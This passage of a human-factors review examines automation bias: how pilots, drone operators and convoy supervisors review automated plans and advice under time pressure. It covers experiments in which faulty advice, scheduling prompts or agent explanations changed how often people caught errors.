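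The survey also suggests that refusing can be difficult. Over 75% of the problems pilots reported with overriding automation involved reprogramming it rather than taking manual control. Under time pressure, accepting the automation's plan is often less work than correcting it. A pilot who notices that the altitude restrictions have disappeared, for example, has to enter them again, possibly while the aircraft is descending through those altitudes.

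In 1995, a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, crashed into a mountain after its crew accepted an unexpected straight-in approach that left them little time. They meant to fly to a navigation point called Rozo but entered "R", which the flight computer matched to a beacon near Bogotá. The aircraft turned away from the airport while descending among mountains, and the crew took almost a minute to notice the turn.

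### New schedules every 30, 45 or 120 seconds

A pilot in a descent has to respond to clearances as they arrive, but designers of planning software can choose how often a person has to review something. The MIT experiments tested the effects of faster and slower review rates.

One operator supervised four simulated vehicles: a helicopter-type drone, a fixed-wing drone, an uncrewed boat and an armed drone. The mission was to find, identify and track hidden, moving targets and destroy the hostile ones. The operator chose the tasks for the plan, and the vehicles divided them up by bidding. Under this arrangement, called management by consent, the operator had to approve every new plan before the vehicles received it.

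When the software rated a new schedule above the current one, a button turned green and a sound played. Pressing the button opened a screen that showed the current and proposed schedules as two shapes, each filled with colour according to how much area the vehicles would search and how many high-, medium- and low-priority tasks they would do. The operator could accept the proposal, keep the current schedule, or try to add a task by dragging it into the plan. A third shape showed the result, and the task popped back out if the vehicles lacked the time or fuel for it.

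*The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, describes an experiment that varied how often software prompted operators to consider a new schedule. The software could produce one about every 10 seconds, but the researchers held schedules back so that prompts came every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. After about half an hour of training, 31 people each completed three 10-minute sessions, one at each rate, in varying order. That meant about 20 prompts in the fastest session, 13 in the middle one and 5 in the slowest. Between prompts, the operators had to identify targets, approve weapon launches and answer text messages.

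Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) found in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* that rapid replanning could cause high workload and ultimately worse mission performance. They measured workload as the share of the session the operator spent on tasks, excluding time spent only watching the screen. Earlier research had found that performance can drop significantly when this share exceeds 70%.

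### Operators who followed the prompts

Only nine of the 31 operators consistently followed the instruction to review a new schedule when the software prompted them. The researchers called these nine "consenters". The other 22 either mostly ignored the prompts or followed them only some of the time.

The name is a little misleading, because these nine consented to the timing of the review but not necessarily to the plan. They changed about 30% of the proposed schedules. They performed significantly better than the other operators and had a lower workload. They were busy for 44% of the session on average, well below the 70% level, and their workload did not differ significantly between the three prompt rates (p = 0.08). Frequent prompts therefore mainly harmed the other operators. Cummings and colleagues conclude that people who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly on their own increased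 their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity.

The experiment doesn't establish that operators should follow the prompts, because the researchers grouped people afterwards by how they had behaved. The consenters played more video games than average and had no military experience, while participants with military experience tended to have negative attitudes towards uncrewed vehicles. Skilled gamers might have done better whether or not they followed the prompts. To find out, the researchers would have had to assign people at random to follow or ignore the prompts.

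To measure what the consenters added to the automation, the researchers had one person play a perfectly obedient operator in 27 further sessions. This person opened every schedule when prompted and accepted it unchanged, usually within half a second. The consenters found more targets than this operator at all three rates, by up to 50%. They also searched up to 30% more area at the two faster rates, but not significantly more at 120 seconds. They did no better at destroying hostile targets, and the researchers detected no improvement in tracking.

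Review by a capable person therefore seems to help, but this comparison probably overstates how much. The consenters were the better performers among 31 people, so they don't represent a typical operator. They could also create new search tasks at any time by clicking on the map, which the obedient operator never did. Some of the extra targets may have come from these searches rather than from catching weaknesses in the proposed schedules.

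Even the consenters searched less area at the 30-second rate than at the 120-second rate. Part of this drop had nothing to do with human judgement, because the rate affected the vehicles directly as well as the person. The vehicles searched when they had no other tasks, and they had more time for this when new tasks had to wait longer for approval. The obedient operator, who did no real reviewing, also tended to cover less ground when the schedule changed more often.

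### Letting operators set the rate

In a follow-up study, *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) gave 29 operators a dial that set the time between prompts from 1 to 360 seconds or turned the prompts off. Each operator completed three 15-minute sessions, with the interval initially set to 30 seconds in one, 45 in another and 120 in the third.

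Operators used the dial in 54 of the 87 sessions (62%). On average, they lengthened the two shorter intervals and shortened the longest one, but the starting rate still influenced their choices.

| | Started at 30 s | Started at 45 s | Started at 120 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators who never changed the interval | 12 of 29 | 13 of 29 | 8 of 29 |
| Mean interval over the session | 65 s | 70 s | 102 s |
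| Median interval over the session | 30 s | 45 s | 93 s |

Clare and colleagues call this a framing effect. It resembles anchoring, except that the first value people saw was a setting, not a plan. Much of it may be inertia. Operators left the dial alone in 33 of the 87 sessions, though only two operators never used it. Either way, the default is likely to matter when people can choose how often to review plans.

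Operators could open the schedule screen whenever they liked, so they could review schedules without a prompt. The average time between reviews did not differ significantly with the starting prompt rate. Neither did workload, although faster prompts had increased workload in the first experiment. Clare and colleagues credit the dial, which let operators regulate how often they switched tasks. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on comparing two experiments, and everyone in the second had used the simulation before.

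Operators still found the fewest targets and tracked them least well when the interval between prompts started at 30 seconds, and they destroyed the most hostile targets when it started at 45. It isn't clear why the starting interval mattered if operators reviewed schedules about equally often. The extra prompts may have been distracting even when operators ignored them. The average interval that operators chose did not correlate with any measure of performance, so there is little support for recommending a particular one.

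The best rate of review may depend on which part of the mission matters most. In *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, an early report on the follow-up, Maere, Clare and Cummings found that more replanning led to more destroyed targets but poorer tracking.

The MIT experiments measured the burden and timing of review, but did not test whether people detect errors. The researchers did not plant faulty schedules among sound ones or determine beforehand which schedules needed changing. The 30% of schedules that consenters changed might have included most of the poor ones, or consenters might have made some good ones worse. The schedules they accepted may also have contained faults.

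The comparison screen also shared a weakness with the storm planner. It presented the proposal using the software's own estimates of what each schedule would achieve. An operator could quickly see which shape had more colour, but had to think about the mission itself to notice if the software had overlooked something, such as a likely hiding place for a target.

### Three effects of time pressure

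Time pressure can make a reviewer approve more faulty plans in three ways. The reviewer may inspect less information, become more inclined to accept plans in general, or become worse at telling faulty plans from sound ones. These can occur together, and inspecting less information can cause the other two.

A review by Edland and Svenson, cited by Olson, gives good evidence that people under time pressure consider less of the available information or treat it more superficially. They also give more weight to the sources they consider most important and tend to stick to one strategy. A hurried pilot might check the new runway and the next altitude but skip the page that lists the later restrictions.

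A shift towards accepting plans and a loss of discrimination can look identical if researchers count only missed errors. The drone operator from earlier rejects 60% of faulty plans and 10% of sound ones. Suppose that under time pressure the operator rejects only 40% of faulty plans. To tell what has changed, researchers also need to know how many sound plans the operator now rejects.

| | Faulty plans rejected | Sound plans rejected | Sensitivity (d') | Criterion (c) |
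|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough time | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Hurried, more inclined to accept | 40% | 4% | 1.53 | 1.02 |
| Hurried, worse at telling plans apart | 40% | 22% | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Hurried, both changes | 40% | 10% | 1.03 | 0.77 |

The remedy depends on why time pressure makes an operator miss faults. An operator who has only become more inclined to accept plans can still recognise faults as well as before, so a reminder of the harm a missed fault could cause might help. It would do little for an operator who can no longer tell sound plans from faulty ones, because that person would reject more of both. They probably need more time or a clearer display.

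Olson and Sarter showed that time pressure reduced detection, from 60% to 40% in this example. They also had the pilots' spoken comments, and in some cases a record of which pages they had opened, so they could distinguish a pilot who never looked at the relevant information from one who looked and missed the error. This makes their method suitable for studying the first effect, a narrower search. But detection rates can't show whether pilots became more willing to accept any clearance or worse at telling sound clearances from flawed ones. Separating the two would require comparing how often pilots refused sound clearances with and without time pressure, and the study couldn't do this because every scenario contained a conflict.

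The MIT software recorded every action, so the researchers could see whether operators opened a new schedule and whether they changed it. Unopened schedules would be a crude sign of a narrower search. If operators accepted a larger share of schedules when prompts came faster, that would be hard to interpret, because a schedule proposed after 30 seconds may differ little from the last one and give the operator less reason to object. The researchers could not measure how well operators told faulty schedules from sound ones, because they did not know which schedules were faulty.

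The MIT prompts also created a different kind of time pressure from that on a pilot in a descent, who must catch a mistake before the aircraft reaches the altitude where it matters. The prompts made reviews more frequent but set no deadline for any one of them, and an operator could ignore a prompt and let the vehicles continue with the current schedule. Other researchers have studied time pressure in process control. Research on teams of uncrewed vehicles has studied it together with agent transparency, meaning how much of a system's plan and reasoning an interface shows.

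## Pilots given wrong advice in an emergency

After an engine failure, a pilot may have only seconds to act, and the machine's proposal may be a single instruction, such as to shut an engine down. Around 2000, researchers gave pilots wrong advice in three simulated emergencies: a failing helicopter engine, an airliner that had to land quickly, and ice building up on an aircraft during approach.

### An instruction to shut down the good engine

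*Techniques For Improving Pilot Recovery From System Failures* (Pritchett, 2001) describes a Georgia Tech study by Davis and Pritchett (2000). Twelve Army pilots flew a full-motion UH-60 helicopter simulator. Their mission was to take medical staff to the site of an aircraft crash, which gave them a reason to keep going after minor faults. An experimenter sat beside each pilot and worked the controls on the pilot's instructions, but never commented on a failure.

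The researchers added a text display above the instrument panel. When something failed, the display showed a message at almost the same moment as the instruments reacted. Some messages were general warnings, while others gave a detailed diagnosis or instructions for recovery.

Each pilot dealt with 14 failures. In the last one, engine 1 was losing power and engine 2 was keeping the helicopter in the air. But the display showed a shaft failure in engine 2, with an instruction to shut that engine down. A pilot who did so lost the only good engine and crashed.

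| What the pilot did | Pilots |
|---|---|
| Disregarded the display and followed the correct procedure | 5 |
| Shut down the good engine and crashed | 4 |
| Reduced power on the good engine, noticed the conflict and recovered | 2 |
| Reduced power on the good engine, then landed without resolving the conflict | 1 |

This was an embedded error, because some of the instruments contradicted the display. The shaft carries power from the engine towards the rotor. If it breaks, the engine spins freely, so its speed (RPM) rises and its torque, the turning force it delivers, falls. The real fault was a torque split, in which one engine weakens and the other takes on more of the load.

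| Instrument reading | If engine 2's shaft had failed | What the pilots saw |
|---|---|---|
| RPM | Lower on engine 1 | Lower on engine 1 |
| Torque on engine 1 | High | Low |
| Torque on engine 2 | Low | High |

Both failures would have produced the RPM reading that the display led pilots to expect, so checking RPM could not show whether the display was right. According to Pritchett, the four pilots who crashed shut the engine down without confirmation from the other instruments. A general reminder to check the instruments might not have saved them, because they needed to check torque in particular.

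The pilots knew how to deal with the fault. All 12 had correctly handled a torque split earlier in the session, when engine 2 was the one failing. Experience didn't seem to help, as pilots with many and few flying hours were spread evenly across the outcomes.

The three pilots who began by reducing power all avoided a crash. The correct procedure for a torque split starts by slowly reducing power on the engine with the higher torque while watching how the other engine responds. These pilots' first step was therefore close to the right one, even though they were following the wrong instruction. It also gave them new evidence while they could still restore power.

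### What a single faulty message can show

Four of the 12 pilots crashed, a rate of 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 65%. The result shows that trained pilots can make this mistake, but the sample is too small to estimate reliably how often they would.

Every pilot also saw the faulty message last, after earlier scenarios had given them good reasons to trust the display. In the scenario just before it, the display correctly gave a warning that the aircraft's own warning system could not provide, and pilots who followed it prevented an accident. Two earlier scenarios involved errors in the aircraft's own indications, a false airspeed reading and a fire light that came on without a fire. A pilot who then noticed that the display and the instruments disagreed could reasonably have suspected the instruments. A faulty message at the start might have misled fewer people.

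No group flew the last scenario without the display, so the study can't measure how many crashes the display caused. The closest available comparison is the earlier torque split, which all 12 pilots handled correctly, whereas five failed to complete the correct procedure in the last scenario. An exact paired test gives a p-value of about 0.06. But the pilots had the display both times, so the difference combines the help it gave in the earlier scenario with the harm it did in the last one, as in the mammogram study. Still, it is hard to believe that a third of these pilots would have shut down their good engine unprompted.

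A real co-pilot might have spoken up, but that might not have solved the problem. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in hiring, summarises a flight-simulation study in which crews were as prone to automation bias as lone pilots. Pilots in that study did better if researchers had explained automation bias to them and encouraged them to verify the system.

### A planner for emergency landings

Once a crew has dealt with the immediate failure, it still has to reach a runway. Emergency checklists commonly end with "Land as soon as possible", so the crew must work out the turns, descents and speed changes itself. These manoeuvres affect one another. A steep descent makes the aircraft faster, a faster aircraft turns more widely, and a wide turn can carry it past its intended path to the runway.

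Chen and Pritchett built a program called the Emergency Flight Planner to predict these effects. A plan was a list of actions, such as turning to a heading, descending to an altitude or extending the flaps. Each action had a trigger, such as an elapsed time or a point on the map. The program used equations of motion to calculate the aircraft's path from its current state, changing the target heading, altitude or speed at each trigger. It could predict most 30-minute flights in under two seconds. The screen showed the path in white, with red for any part that would exceed the aircraft's limits.

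Twelve airline pilots tested the program in a desktop simulator of a Boeing 747. They had 15 minutes to plan an approach, then flew it. Each pilot made two flights with only paper charts, two with an empty planner that checked the plan they entered, and two with a planner that already contained a workable plan, which they could accept, change or ignore. In each pair of flights, one emergency affected how the aircraft flew, such as a stuck rudder, and the other required a quick landing in an undamaged aircraft, such as a cargo fire.

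In six of the 72 flights, the pilot failed to settle onto the correct approach path by 500 feet above the ground. In five of these, the planner was not the pilot's main guide, and in the sixth, the pilot tried to follow the suggested plan. This is weak evidence that the planner helped, because a third of all the flights had no planner and pilots often ignored it when they had it.

### Why checking the pilot's own plan made things worse

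The planner that only checked pilots' plans had the worst results. Pilots took longer to land with it (p = 0.035), and they reported a higher workload during planning than with either charts alone or the ready-made plan.

Entering a plan was part of the trouble. The ready-made plans contained 13 or 14 actions, and a pilot starting from an empty list had to key in each action. Pilots found the keyboard cumbersome and sometimes confusing. Pritchett acknowledges that this may have made the checking function look worse than it was.

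The program could show that a plan would work, but not that a shorter one existed, and a better keyboard would not have changed that. A pilot with a slow but workable plan saw a white line all the way to the runway, which gave no reason to look for a faster one. The plans pilots entered took an average of 1.5 minutes longer than the ready-made ones, and pilots who followed them landed later.

This complicates the case for critiquing as a remedy, which looked promising in the blood-bank study. Critiquing is easy to use only if the program can get the person's plan without much extra typing.

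Pritchett concludes that a practical aid must be able to suggest plans. The ready-made plans beat the empty planner on every measure, and pilots strongly preferred them. But pilots who had them did not land significantly sooner than pilots with paper charts, so the evidence that suggestions help is weaker than the evidence that the empty planner hindered pilots.

A planner with a fixed set of limits could also suggest a workable plan that had the wrong priorities for the emergency. The ready-made plans stayed within all the published speed limits, but in a fire or medical emergency, several pilots deliberately exceeded the limits for flying with flaps extended to land sooner. They were more cautious in a damaged aircraft.

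### A plan based on the wrong aircraft

On a seventh flight, the planner's model of the aircraft was wrong. Damage had reduced the aircraft's ability to turn left, but the planner showed the opposite and based its predictions on this error. Four pilots had only charts, four had the planner without a ready-made plan, and four had the planner with a ready-made plan, which was now faulty.

Four of the eight pilots with a planner appeared to follow its path. Three of those four overshot the line to the runway, compared with two of the eight pilots who did not follow a planner. Following the planner added an average of 178 seconds and 12.2 nautical miles to the flight.

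These numbers are too small to establish an effect. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.22 for the difference in overshoots. The pilots also chose for themselves whether to follow the planner. Still, the extra three minutes could matter a great deal in a damaged aircraft.

This fault was also harder to find than the one on the helicopter display. Pilots probably could not have found it by studying the planned path, because the program checked that path against the same wrong model. Their best evidence was how the aircraft handled once they took the controls. By then they had spent 15 minutes planning and had to work out a new approach while flying.

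### Ice on the wing or the tail

The icing experiment included a group without advice, so it can show what wrong advice did to pilots' performance.

Ice on a wing can make it stall, or suddenly lose much of its lift. Ice can also stall the tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back, which pitches the nose down. A pilot recovers from a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power, but from a tailplane stall by pulling the nose up and retracting the flaps. The response to one can make the other worse, so the pilot has to know where the ice is.

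*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports a survey in which 93% of 386 regional airline pilots said they mainly looked for ice by eye, but pilots can't always see the tailplane. The survey also found gaps and misconceptions in their knowledge of icing.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) divided 27 commercial pilots into three groups of nine. One group had no decision aid, another had a status display that showed where the ice was, and the third had a command display that showed what to do about it. Each pilot flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator: eight with wing ice, eight with tailplane ice and four with no ice. The simulator reproduced the shaking in the controls or airframe that a pilot might feel in real icing, so pilots had some evidence besides the display. The displays were right 70% of the time.

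| | Stall rate |
|---|---|
| No decision aid | 30.0% |
| Aid with accurate information | 18.1% |
| Aid with inaccurate information | 88.9% |

Pilots avoided a stall 70% of the time without an aid, but only 11% of the time when an aid gave them inaccurate information. The inaccurate information seems to have caused stalls that pilots could often have prevented on their own.

Accurate information lowered the stall rate by 12 percentage points, while inaccurate information raised it by 59. Let a be the reduction from accurate information, b the increase from inaccurate information, and r the share of the time that the aid is right. The aid prevents more stalls than it causes if

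r × a > (1 − r) × b, or r > b / (a + b).

With these figures, the aid would have to be right about 83% of the time for the expected stall rate to be the same as with no aid. If it is right 70% of the time, the expected stall rate is about 39%, which is worse than with no aid.

This estimate is rough. It treats the rates as fixed, but pilots might check a more reliable aid less carefully, which would make its rare errors more harmful. The figures also come from only nine pilots per group, but the gap between 30% and 89% is much larger than any in the storm study.

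Wrong advice did so much harm even though the pilots had plenty of chances to learn that the aid was unreliable. It was wrong three times in ten, but knowing that rate would not have told them which advice was wrong. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, by McGuirl and Sarter, argues that people who know only an automated system's overall reliability will struggle to decide whether to follow its advice in a particular case.

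One possible remedy is to show how confident the system is in each piece of advice. *Beyond Recommendations* cites several studies in which this helped people rely on AI advice more appropriately. This works only if confidence falls when the system is likely to be wrong, but some models are wrong with high confidence.

### Status displays and command displays

The stall rates above combine the two kinds of display. With either kind, pilots performed better than with no aid when the display was accurate and worse when it was inaccurate. Inaccurate information was particularly harmful with command displays and when the type of icing was unfamiliar, according to Sarter and Schroeder's paper on the experiment, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*.

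The likely reason is that a pilot who sees a status display reading "tailplane ice" still has to think of the right response, and may notice while doing so that the shaking feels more like wing ice. A pilot who sees only an instruction can carry it out without considering where the ice is. A status display offers limited protection, however, because pilots who believe a wrong diagnosis will choose the wrong response.

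The helicopter display in the last scenario gave both a diagnosis and an instruction, and four pilots still crashed, so adding a diagnosis to a command does not guarantee that people will check the command. The earlier helicopter scenarios suggest that instructions may not save much time. Pilots found the display more helpful as its diagnosis became more detailed, but further information did not make it more helpful. Fewer pilots said the display sped up their decisions when it included recovery instructions than when it described the failure's implications for the aircraft. These findings rest on pilots' impressions because the researchers could not measure response times reliably.

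Army pilots drill the procedures for common failures, so they may only need to know which failure they have. Pritchett found that more informative messages were useful for failures that pilots had not trained for. Pilots most need advice on unfamiliar problems, but the icing experiment suggests that wrong advice also does the most harm in those cases, probably because pilots have less knowledge to check it against.

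Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. That standard seems too strict, since a command display that is almost always right could save enough time to outweigh its rare errors. Bragg and colleagues, including Sarter, suggest a more flexible rule, with a command display when a pilot must respond immediately and a status display when there is more time or when a wrong action would be very serious. But many emergencies are both urgent and serious. A stall close to the ground requires an immediate response, and the wrong one could kill everyone on board. In such cases the choice depends on how often the aid is wrong and how much time the command saves, which designers would have to measure for each type of emergency.

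### Reviewing an order in seconds

The MIT operators could ignore a proposal fairly safely, but a pilot with only seconds to act can't. If a pilot hesitates over a correct instruction during a stall, the aircraft keeps losing height. Doubting a correct instruction therefore does much more harm in the cockpit, so pilots can't simply become more suspicious of every instruction.

No pilot in the helicopter study had extra time, so the study can't show how many of the crashes resulted from haste. Evidence from other fields is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, notes that the effect of time pressure on automation bias may depend on the task.

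Giving pilots information before an emergency can leave them more time to think when one happens. The continuous support in *Beyond Recommendations* marked possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, during normal flight, so pilots already had some idea of their options when something went wrong. A procedure can also give pilots more time by starting with a step they can undo. For example, reducing power on an engine is easier to reverse than shutting it down.

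When a failure comes without warning, the pilot has to check the advice quickly. A few seconds is enough time to look at one reading, but not to compare several alternatives. Designers can work out in advance which reading would distinguish the diagnosed failure from similar ones, and show it next to the instruction. On the helicopter display, that reading would have been the torque of both engines, shown beside the order to shut down engine 2.

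## Rerouting a military convoy with an agent that explains itself

Software can also help people check its advice by giving its reasons. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments that tested this for the US Army Research Laboratory. Participants supervised a simulated military convoy and decided whether to accept new routes from RoboLeader, a software agent that plans for a team of vehicles.

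In the first experiment, people who received a short reason with each proposal accepted far fewer wrong ones. Most of this benefit disappeared when the agent also gave the age of its information. In the second experiment, participants could see hazards on both routes, and reasons made little difference.

### Eighteen decisions in three missions

Sixty people completed each experiment, 20 for each version of the agent's messages. They came from a university participant pool in Florida, and their average age was about 21. After an hour and a half of training and a test, each person led a convoy through three missions of about 30 minutes. The convoy consisted of the participant's own vehicle, an uncrewed ground vehicle and a drone.

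RoboLeader proposed leaving the planned route six times per mission, and two of the six proposals were wrong. Each person reviewed 18 proposals over three missions, so someone who accepted all of them would have made the right decision 12 times.

Participants also had to watch the vehicles' camera feeds and click on threats while ignoring civilians and friendly soldiers. Text messages arrived about every 30 seconds, some of them meant for other units. Command also asked 18 questions per mission, such as how many dump trucks the convoy had passed. The work may have been dull, since the researchers had to dismiss five people across the two experiments for falling asleep.

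Participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge a proposal, and then the simulation paused for as long as they needed to accept or reject it. Their other tasks could make them miss a message before the pause, but didn't force them to decide quickly, the way an emergency in a cockpit does.

### A detour around a hazard that has gone

Suppose the map shows an icon for a possible improvised explosive device (IED) on the planned route. Command then sends a message that the area is clear, but RoboLeader still proposes a detour. The report's sample messages indicate what each group in the first experiment would have seen.

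| Group | Message from RoboLeader |
|---|---|
| No reason | A recommendation to change the route |
| Reason | "Recommend revise convoy route due to Potential IED" |
| Reason and time | The same message, followed by "TOR: 1" |

"TOR" stands for time of report, so the agent received this information an hour ago. The added reasons belong to one level of a three-level model of agent transparency, which also covers an agent's goals and predictions.

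The participant should reject the detour because command has said that the planned route is safe. The detour is an embedded error, since all three groups had the information to choose the right route. But they had to pick out command's update from the other messages, remember it, and connect it with the icon on the map.

The reason gave participants no new information, because the icon already showed the hazard. But it named the hazard just as they were deciding, which may have reminded them of what command had said about it.

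The time of the report could also have helped. Command's updates arrived during a half-hour mission, while Wright and colleagues give one, four and six hours as examples of a report's age. A participant who compared them would have trusted command's newer information. But the researchers explained what the time meant without explaining how to use it.

Accepting a wrong proposal in the first experiment was also a fairly mild mistake. The researchers had told participants that the alternative route was at least as safe as the original, so the likely result was an unnecessary detour. Participants who weren't sure they had read command's message correctly had a sensible reason to accept. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that participants in this experiment had no strong reason to reject the agent's route, so some of the acceptances the researchers call complacent may have been cautious.

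### What reasons changed in the first experiment

The table gives the average for each group of 20.

| First experiment | No reason | Reason | Reason and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.15 | 2.65 |
| Sound proposals refused, out of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Seconds to decide on a wrong proposal | 7.6 | 7.2 | 7.9 |
| Seconds when wrongly accepting it | 8.0 | 6.1 | 7.9 |
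| Seconds when correctly rejecting it | 7.5 | 7.5 | 8.1 |
| Trust in the agent, from 12 to 84 | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

Some figures differ between the report's tables. One table lists overall decision times of 3 to 4 seconds, which must be wrong because both acceptances and rejections took longer than that on average. Another gives 0.75, 0.93 and 0.34 for sound proposals refused. The last two can't be simple averages of whole numbers for 20 people, so the figures above are probably more reliable.

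The group that saw only reasons accepted significantly fewer wrong proposals than the group that saw no reasons (p = 0.001) and the group that saw both reasons and the time (p = 0.016). The difference between the other two groups could be due to chance.

Much of the benefit came from people who would otherwise have accepted everything. Six of the 20 people who weren't shown reasons accepted all six wrong proposals, making up 36 of that group's 65 wrong acceptances. Nobody in the group shown reasons accepted all six, but two people did in the group that also saw the time.

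Reasons also seem to have made people more willing to refuse proposals in general. In the reason group, 14 people refused at least one sound proposal, compared with seven in the group without reasons and six in the group that saw the time. But each of those 14 refused few sound proposals, so the reason group still made the most correct decisions.

The reason group reported the least trust in RoboLeader, although only its difference from the group that saw the time was statistically significant. They may have trusted it less because they noticed more of its mistakes. Participants rated their trust after all three missions, so the ratings can't show whether low trust made them more careful or catching errors lowered their trust.

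Decision times are even harder to interpret. Wright and colleagues treat a quick acceptance as a possible sign of complacency. By this measure, the reason group looks the most complacent, because it was fastest when accepting wrong proposals, but it also accepted them least often. People can decide quickly because they have understood a message, so speed alone is weak evidence of how carefully they checked.

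### Seeing the hazards on both routes

In the second experiment, the map also showed hazards on the agent's proposed route. Participants typically had one piece of information about the planned route and two about the alternative. RoboLeader's reasons were also longer. A sample message listed a potential IED (high importance), a potential sniper (medium) and dense fog (low). The third group also saw when the agent had received each report.

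| Second experiment | No reason | Reason | Reason and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals accepted, out of 6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Sound proposals refused, out of 12 | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
| Seconds to decide on a wrong proposal | 11.1 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Seconds when wrongly accepting it | 12.2 | 14.4 | 12.4 |
| Seconds when correctly rejecting it | 10.8 | 11.3 | 12.5 |
| Trust in the agent, from 12 to 84 | 51.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |

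The three groups did not differ significantly in wrong acceptances, wrong refusals or trust. Since people given no reasons accepted only one wrong proposal in six, reasons could not have reduced that rate by much.

But people without reasons refused nearly a third of the sound proposals, which left plenty of room for improvement, and people with reasons did no better. This result is more informative, because the agent's ratings were meant to explain why a route with two minor hazards might be better than one with a single serious hazard. All three groups averaged between 13.2 and 13.4 correct decisions out of 18, not much better than the 12 they would have got by accepting everything.

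Adding the time may have done some harm here too. The group that saw the time accepted an average of 0.6 more wrong proposals than the reason group (95% confidence interval about −0.3 to 1.5). This result is compatible with no effect, or with one nearly as large as in the first experiment.

Wright and colleagues suspect complacency in this group partly because its members accepted wrong proposals about as quickly as they rejected them. But another table in the report lists the average time for those acceptances as 15.7 seconds instead of 12.4, which would make them slower than the rejections. The times in that table also vary much more, so a few very slow decisions could explain the gap. Either way, the times are weak evidence of complacency.

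### Did the extra detail overload people?

Participants who received the most detailed messages reported the lowest average workload of the three groups in both experiments. This is evidence against Wright and colleagues' suggestion that those messages began to overwhelm them.

| Reported workload | No reason | Reason | Reason and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 64.7 | 65.2 | 60.7 |
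| Second experiment | 67.0 | 62.8 | 61.5 |

These differences are not statistically significant, but they are the opposite of what we would expect from overload. In the first experiment, the people who saw the time also reported less time pressure and frustration than the reason group, and their pupils, which tend to widen under mental effort, were no larger. A single extra number seems unlikely to have overwhelmed them, especially with the simulation paused.

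*Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (Wright, 2016), a dissertation on the same experiments, connects the findings to earlier research in which ambiguous information increased workload and encouraged complacency. These experiments found the complacency but not the increased workload. Wright and colleagues suggest that low time pressure could mean that people had disengaged. That is possible, but workload can't help to test the explanation if both high and low workload count as signs of complacency.

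In the first experiment, the people who saw the time also answered questions about their surroundings better than the reason group did. Wright and colleagues think these people may have paid more attention to the surroundings and less to the route decisions. That would explain their mistakes without assuming they were overloaded, though the eye-tracking results don't show where each person was looking when the important messages arrived.

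Overload is more plausible in the second experiment, where the longest messages contained three hazards, three ratings and three times. People who received them spotted an average of 40 threats on the camera feeds, compared with 48 in the reason group (p = 0.052). Across all three groups, people with less working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while doing another task) also accepted more wrong proposals.

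### Added detail as false reassurance

Including the time of each report may also have made RoboLeader's proposals look better founded. A message that gives a hazard and the time it was reported may seem more credible than one that gives only the hazard, even if command has since said that the hazard is gone.

The first experiment fits this explanation fairly well. Compared with the reason group, people who saw the time trusted the agent more, accepted more wrong proposals and refused slightly fewer sound ones. In the second experiment, people who saw the time again accepted more proposals of both kinds, but these differences could be due to chance. Their trust was almost unchanged.

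Wright and colleagues offer a slightly different explanation, that participants didn't know what to make of the time and so deferred to the agent. Comparing responses to newer and older information could help separate the two explanations. If the time reassured people, they should have accepted more proposals when it was recent, whereas its age should have mattered less if it just confused them. The published results are grouped by type of message, not by the age of the information, so they don't allow this comparison.

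Even a plain reason may sometimes be enough to reassure people. In *(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations* (2024), 90 participants solved traffic-route problems with recommendations from an AI system. Those who also received reasons behaved more complacently, whereas reasons made people less complacent in the first convoy experiment. The agent's reason may have helped the convoy participants because they could compare it with command's messages. A reason that people can't check against anything else may only make a recommendation more persuasive.

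Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues report a more favourable result in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*. Greater transparency made people's use of automation more accurate, but letting them choose how much information to see did not improve accuracy over a fixed setting. Transparency's effect probably depends on what the added information lets a person check. In the convoy task, designers could have given participants a clear use for the time by showing the agent's report beside command's latest message and marking which was newer.

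### Who accepted the wrong routes?

Before the missions, the researchers measured working memory, two kinds of spatial ability, and how well people thought they could control their attention. They also estimated each person's complacency potential, or tendency to check automation too little, from a questionnaire on attitudes to automation.

In the first experiment, people who were better at mentally rotating objects made better route decisions. Their advantage was clearest in the reason group. Complacency potential made no detectable difference.

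In the second experiment, mental rotation no longer predicted route decisions, but complacency potential and the ability to work out directions from a map did. Wright and colleagues conclude that individual differences matter more when people have more information to combine. They may be right, but they tested many traits against many outcomes, so some of these associations could easily be due to chance. They also split groups of 20 into high and low scorers, which left as few as five people on one side.

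In the second experiment, people who scored high on complacency potential caught fewer wrong proposals than low scorers when the agent gave reasons, as expected if they were more inclined to accept whatever RoboLeader suggested. But they also refused more sound proposals and trusted the agent less. They seem to have been worse at telling good proposals from bad ones, so this result doesn't look much like complacency either.

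An imbalance in these scores could also have hidden a benefit of reasons. By chance, 15 of the 20 people in the second experiment's reason group had high complacency potential, compared with eight in the group without reasons. The reason group's average score was about four points higher, and across the experiment each extra point went with about 0.28 fewer correct decisions. The imbalance could therefore have lowered the reason group's results by about one correct decision per person. This adjustment is rough, but it is much larger than the 0.1 difference between the groups, so the finding that reasons made no difference is less certain.

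### What a comparison of the two experiments can establish

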